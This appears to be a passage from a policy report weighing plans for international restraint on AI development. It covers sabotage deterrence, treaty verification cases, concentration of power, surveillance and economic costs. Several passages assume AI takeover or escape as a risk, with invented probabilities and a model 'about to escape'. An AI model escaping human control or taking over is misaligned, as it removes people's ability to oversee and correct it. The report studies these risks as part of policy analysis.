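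In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the risk of sabotage can make waiting better than racing against a rival that waits. With s = 0.5, a country facing such a rival gets 0.5 by racing and 0.45 by waiting. Suppose successful sabotage returns the racing country to the shared order and lowers its payoff by another 0.1, leaving it with 0.35. If d is the chance that sabotage succeeds, the expected payoff from racing is 0.5(1 − d) + 0.35d. Waiting is better when d exceeds one in three.

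Carlsmith sees a serious advantage in this kind of restraint, which could grow out of existing rivalries without a treaty or a new institution. But he considers it dangerously unstable, partly because it fails if countries learn to defend their projects. A country could bury its data centres, spread them out or keep copies of its models elsewhere. In the example, it would have reason to race again if this brought d below one in three. These preparations might also provoke an attack by a rival that feared it would soon lose the chance.

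Sabotage also requires a visible target and a shared idea of what justifies an attack. A country cannot strike a project it hasn't found, and secret projects are the main danger to an agreement. A country might also mistake an ordinary commercial training run for an attempt at domination. Carlsmith warns that attacks between great powers could lead to a war that threatens the whole future.

Plan A's threat to destroy data centres is similar, but it would back up an agreement. Inspectors would know where the targets were, and the two governments could agree beforehand on what counted as a violation. That would remove some of the worst uncertainty, but it would not resolve Davidson's doubt that a government would carry out the threat.

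### Two treaties that were broken

Detecting a violation is only part of the task. A 1989 US government paper on the START nuclear treaty, cited by Gan, distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Two earlier treaties show how much can go wrong at each step.

#### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped to bring the treaty about, then greatly expanded its own weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed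 contaminated meat. Other countries were suspicious, but they learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Carlsmith mentions this case as a parallel for secret research on algorithms. It weakens the case for plans that rely on whistleblowers, since a very large workforce kept the secret for well over a decade. Suspicion also contributed to the cheating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans when they renounced biological weapons. This resembles a stag hunt in which one side defects because it is sure the other already has.

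The convention is an imperfect parallel for limits on frontier training runs, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory but a frontier training run is hard to disguise. It is a closer parallel for a ban on algorithm research, which experts can do in ordinary buildings and pass off as other work.

#### Illicit CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. All production of CFC-11 was supposed to have ended by 2010. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Their findings suggested new production in eastern Asia.

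Investigators from an environmental group then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the chemical. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and global emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level by 2019.

This case is much more encouraging. Scientists could measure the gas without entering a factory or asking anyone's permission, and China, the suspected country, had little reason to protect the violators. The evidence pointed to companies evading the rules to save money, not to a government seeking a military advantage. China might have behaved very differently if the factories had belonged to a secret state programme.

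Detection was still slow compared with what an AI agreement would need. About six years passed between the start of the increase and the published discovery, and investigators needed another year to trace much of it to a region. The delay did limited damage because the ozone layer changes slowly. In six years, at the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a secret AI project with 1% of the leader's computing power would have time to reach parity and continue for another year and a half.

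The Montreal Protocol restricts gases that spread around the world, but AI development emits nothing comparable. The closest equivalent is the heat from a large data centre, which can't be used to detect a small team's research. An agreement limited to large training runs could therefore work somewhat like the Protocol, if inspectors could find violations in months instead of years. To keep the agreement in place for long, governments would have to keep tightening their detection standards as the time available to respond to a violation shrank, or schedule an earlier restart.

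## Does restraint replace one danger with another?

A plan could stop every rival from racing, prevent loss of control and still do great harm. The authority enforcing it might abuse its power or spy on ordinary people. Enforcement might start a war, and the restrictions might cause a recession or turn voters against AI safety. An unrestrained race carries some of these dangers too, so only the danger a plan adds should count against it.

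### Regulators and owners

Carlsmith worries most about concentration of power, though he doesn't think every kind of restraint leads to it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs that others develop. Both industries still have many companies. A corrupt official in a similar agency for AI could treat a company unfairly but would have no powerful AI to use against the public.

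The danger is greater when one organisation both owns a technology and judges its safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics complained that it was too lenient, and in 1974 Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

This separation would be harder to achieve between countries, because rivals would not trust an international regulator with their designs. They might instead merge their work into a joint project, leaving no secrets to protect from each other, or one country might become strong enough to impose rules on the rest. Carlsmith recounts that Amodei suggested something similar to the second option in 2024, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority, then share the benefits with countries that supported it. In both arrangements, the people who decide whether the next model is safe also gain the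 power it brings.

| Arrangement | Who decides what is safe | Who controls the most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | A government agency | Several companies |
| Plan A, before the handover to AI | American and Chinese regulators | Companies in several countries |
| MIRI's treaty | A council led by the United States and China | The owners of existing models |
| Joint international project | The project's members | The same members |
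| Rules imposed by one country or coalition | That country or coalition | The same country or coalition |

MIRI's treaty avoids a single owner at first. But one of its suggested conditions for ending the halt is an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously, so the problem of a single owner could return when the halt ends.

Unchecked development may be worse. Scher and colleagues fear that as few as one to ten people could control a superintelligence. Carlsmith adds that racing for a lead can concentrate power even if the winner plans to use that lead to work on safety.

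Suppose, using invented numbers, that a race has a 30% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and a 20% chance of ending in dictatorship if people stay in control. The overall chance of dictatorship is then 0.7 × 20% = 14%, and the chance of either disaster is 44%. A plan that cut the takeover risk to 10% would raise the overall chance of dictatorship to 18% even if it did nothing to help a would-be dictator, because people would be more likely to stay in control. If the plan also raised the chance of dictatorship under human control from 20% to 30%, the chance of either disaster would be 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 37%, which is still lower than in the race. The plan would remain better until the chance of dictatorship under human control reached about 38%. This comparison treats the two disasters as equally bad, which many people would dispute.

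Extra time could help countries strengthen their checks and balances. But Carlsmith warns that power can also become more concentrated during a pause, whereas technical knowledge about safety is less likely to be lost.

### Watching data centres and watching people

Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre and measure its electricity use without learning much about anyone's private life, provided they don't read what customers ask the models. Monitoring research would be more intrusive, because research takes place in conversations, in notebooks and on ordinary computers.

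Governments already ban some research, such as work on chemical and biological weapons. Carlsmith thinks a serious national ban on dangerous AI research would deter many people. But he fears the surveillance a government would need to be highly confident that nobody was breaking the ban, especially in other countries.

The burden of monitoring falls mostly on innocent people. Suppose 20,000 people have the skills for forbidden research and 20 of them secretly do it. A system that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 18 violators and about 1,000 innocent people. If training became cheap enough for 10 million computer owners to do it, and 100 did, the same system would flag 90 violators and about 500,000 innocent people. Investigators would have to question these people, search their computers or ignore most of the warnings.

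That situation could arise fairly soon as training comes to need less computing power. At the rate of progress assumed for MIRI's treaty, its limit on unregistered chips would have to fall from 16 H100s to a tenth of one by about the spring of 2030. Many gaming computers are at least that powerful. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they say it would be morally undesirable to try.

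This is one of their reasons for restricting research now. If the ban slowed algorithmic progress, governments could watch thousands of researchers instead of millions of computer owners. Someone who found even that unacceptable could support a shorter pause that relied only on chip controls and ended before small computers became dangerous. Waiting periods and limits on known companies need much less surveillance than either plan.

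People would also face surveillance under the baseline. AI makes it cheaper for governments to analyse calls, messages and camera footage. The Institute for Progress wants intelligence agencies to help AI companies monitor their computer systems and premises more closely, because automated research will make the companies' secrets more valuable to thieves. But that monitoring would mainly affect people who work with frontier AI.

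Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, international controls and transparency as safeguards. A narrow power might let inspectors search for illegal training but forbid them from sharing their findings with tax officials or the police. This rule would be easier to enforce for chip records than for a system that already collected researchers' private messages.

### Sanctions, cyberattacks and strikes

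An agreement may also need a way to punish a government that refuses to comply. Even sanctions, which look like the safest choice, can make a country desperate. In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off most of Japan's oil, hoping to restrain its expansion. Japanese leaders decided to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia before Japan's reserves ran out, and attacked Pearl Harbor that December. A government that expected a chip embargo to leave it permanently behind might also decide to fight while it could.

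Cyberattacks can do damage without killing anyone, but attackers cannot always contain them. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and spread to computers in many other countries, but it did not start a war.

Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and neither strike led to a wider war. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the first attack pushed Iraq into a more determined, secret effort to build nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre could likewise push a country to develop AI with more determination and in secret. Neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so the lack of escalation in these cases offers little reassurance about an attack on China or the United States, which do.

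An AI race could also cause a war. Scher and colleagues warn that new AI capabilities might undermine nuclear deterrence and tempt a country to strike first, for example if AI helped it find an enemy's missile submarines. Carlsmith thinks this gives governments a reason to accept restraint even if they doubt that AI will escape human control. These governments may still fear that a rival will use AI to gain military supremacy, or that someone will start a war to prevent that.

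The comparison depends on how long each danger lasts. As an illustration, a ten-year agreement that carried a 0.5% chance of war each year would have a total risk of about 4.9%, while a three-year race with a 2% yearly chance would have one of about 5.9%. If the agreement lasted 15 years, its total risk would be about 7.2%, higher than the race's. An agreement that only postponed the race could expose people to both risks.

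The concern that restraint replaces one danger with another applies most to plans that threaten force against members or outsiders, including MIRI's treaty, Plan A and deterrence by sabotage. National speed limits and company pledges don't need such threats.

A longer warning period would make force less necessary. Scher and colleagues say that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Other countries could use that time for diplomacy and sanctions. MIRI's draft instead keeps the chips so that people can go on using AI, which leaves less time to respond. Amodei said in September that an agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating would not threaten a country's military survival, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*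 (2026). A limited agreement would slow AI less, but governments would have less reason to go to war over a violation.

### What a slowdown would cost the economy

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% from July to September 2026, according to the first official estimate (Boston 25 News, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Business investment outside housing rose by 12.7%, and investment in information-processing equipment rose by 37.4%. An Oxford Economics economist expected growth to become "increasingly reliant on a capex boom" driven by AI, defence and inventories (RTTNews, *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3*, 2026).

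Cutting this investment would reduce measured output by less than these figures suggest. When a company buys an imported server for $1 million, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for imports, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. The economist Menzie Chinn found in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that AI-related imports subtracted roughly as much from growth that quarter as AI-related investment added. Building data centres and power stations matters more for local employment than buying imported equipment does.

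A slowdown could do more damage through the stock market. Axios reported that expectations about AI support roughly 40% of the market's value and that a record one-third of American wealth depends on the same shares. If so, a 30% fall in their price would wipe out about a tenth of the country's wealth. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that consumer spending has grown mainly because richer households are spending their stock gains, while wages have barely kept ahead of prices. A crash could therefore hurt shops and restaurants that have nothing to do with AI.

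Investors keep adding to this exposure. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, the largest amount in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). As more people invest on the assumption of rapid progress, more of them will oppose a law that slows it.

Some of these losses could happen anyway, because the boom might end without restrictions. Slower AI investment would also free resources for other uses. The National Memo reports that businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers, that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since early 2025, and that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. A government should therefore judge a plan against an economy that already has these problems.

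The losses from restraint also depend on what a plan permits. A stop on training lets companies keep selling their existing models, and Plan A lets data centres grow. Dismantling the chip industry would do much more economic damage. All of these plans could delay useful products, including life-saving medical treatments. The Institute for Progress's version of pacing would limit this loss by putting more resources into practical applications.

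### Protection for the companies in front

Smaller developers fear that a freeze would make the leaders' advantage permanent. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If everyone stopped training, it would remain behind. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that rivals shut out in this way might have to sell themselves to a larger company or close.

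These critics compete with the leaders or have long opposed their market power, but the mechanism is real, and its strength depends on the rule. Under a common ceiling at today's frontier, Bellamy's institute could keep training until its models were as capable as the leaders', though the largest companies would still have more chips, money and customers. Under MIRI's treaty, the leaders could keep using models that nobody else could legally reproduce.

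Companies that slow down together may also face lawsuits. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of an illegal deal that would delay improvements to paid AI subscriptions, NPR reported. A law setting the same limits would give companies a better defence and let smaller developers object before it took effect.

### How a bad restriction could discredit a better one

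People can see what they lose because of a restriction, but not the disaster it may have prevented. If a government banned something harmless or exaggerated the danger, voters might reject the next restriction even if the evidence for it was much stronger. Carlsmith lists such a backlash among the ways restraint could do more harm than good.

The Institute for Progress gives a broad ban on new data centres as an example of a bad restriction. It would slow AI research but also reduce the computing power available for medicine or safety. The institute thinks such a ban is more likely if governments do nothing until AI has caused serious disruption, because frightened politicians would then have little time to design something better. The baseline of doing nothing now therefore includes a risk of bad regulation as well as a risk of no regulation.

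Distrust makes either outcome more likely. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, described distrust of the industry, and of safety advocates from inside it, as the critical barrier to a pause. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals got a "chilly reception" outside his company. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, accused Anthropic of wanting regulation that would put its own associates in charge of its competitors. Such distrust does not show that the proposals are wrong, and a law could answer part of the criticism by barring evaluators with financial or close personal ties to any AI company.

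### Can institutions prevent the abuse?

Carlsmith suggests divided oversight, transparency and sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless legislators renew it. Courts could provide a further check. The history of American surveillance includes examples of these safeguards working together and failing.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave investigators wider access to business records until the end of 2005, then renewed the power several times. From 2006, a secret court let the government use it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The public learned of this in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. In May 2015, an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. The power lapsed on 1 June, and the next day Congress passed a law ending the bulk collection.

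The deadline achieved little while the programme was secret, because few people knew what to object to. Once the programme became public, the deadline forced Congress to act. The two courts also reached opposite conclusions, and only the second heard from the programme's opponents in public. A sunset clause on AI inspections would therefore work best if the inspectors had to publish how many people they searched and what they found.

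A sunset clause on the AI limits themselves is riskier, because developers could stockpile chips and prepare to race on the day the limits expired. Legislators could reduce this danger by voting on renewal a year early and, if they rejected it, lifting the limits in stages.

Aviation offers better evidence for divided oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which then crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the European Union a day later, and the United States a day after that. Foreign regulators could act on their own judgement when the American one hesitated. Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft is also a warning that evaluators inside AI companies need to be employed by someone other than the company they assess.

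One drawback of dividing authority is that each additional body with a veto can block a reasonable decision. If any one of several AI regulators could stop a model, approval might become almost impossible, but if all of them had to agree to stop it, one captured agency could let a dangerous model through.

Published decisions make favouritism easier to spot. The Food and Drug Administration publishes its scientific reviews of many drugs it approves, with trade secrets removed. An AI regulator could do the same, but the removed part of a safety case might be the part that outsiders most need to check. The regulator could let a second group of experts see the full evidence and publish their conclusion.

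The EU's Court of Justice can already cancel, reduce or increase fines imposed on model developers under the AI Act. Amodei's plan would require regulators to follow a defined administrative process before blocking a model, as Hot Air noted. Courts can be too slow if a model is about to escape, so a law could let officials stop it immediately with an order that expires after, say, 30 days unless a judge extends it. Judges would need independent technical advice, or they might defer to the agency.

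These safeguards are much weaker between countries. The United States refused to comply with a 1986 International Court of Justice ruling against its actions in Nicaragua, and China rejected a 2016 ruling on its claims in the South China Sea. Neither is likely to let foreign judges decide whether it may train an AI model or attack a rival's data centre. An international plan would have to rely mainly on published evidence and on each government's willingness to object. A country that could enforce the rules alone could ignore both the evidence and the objections.
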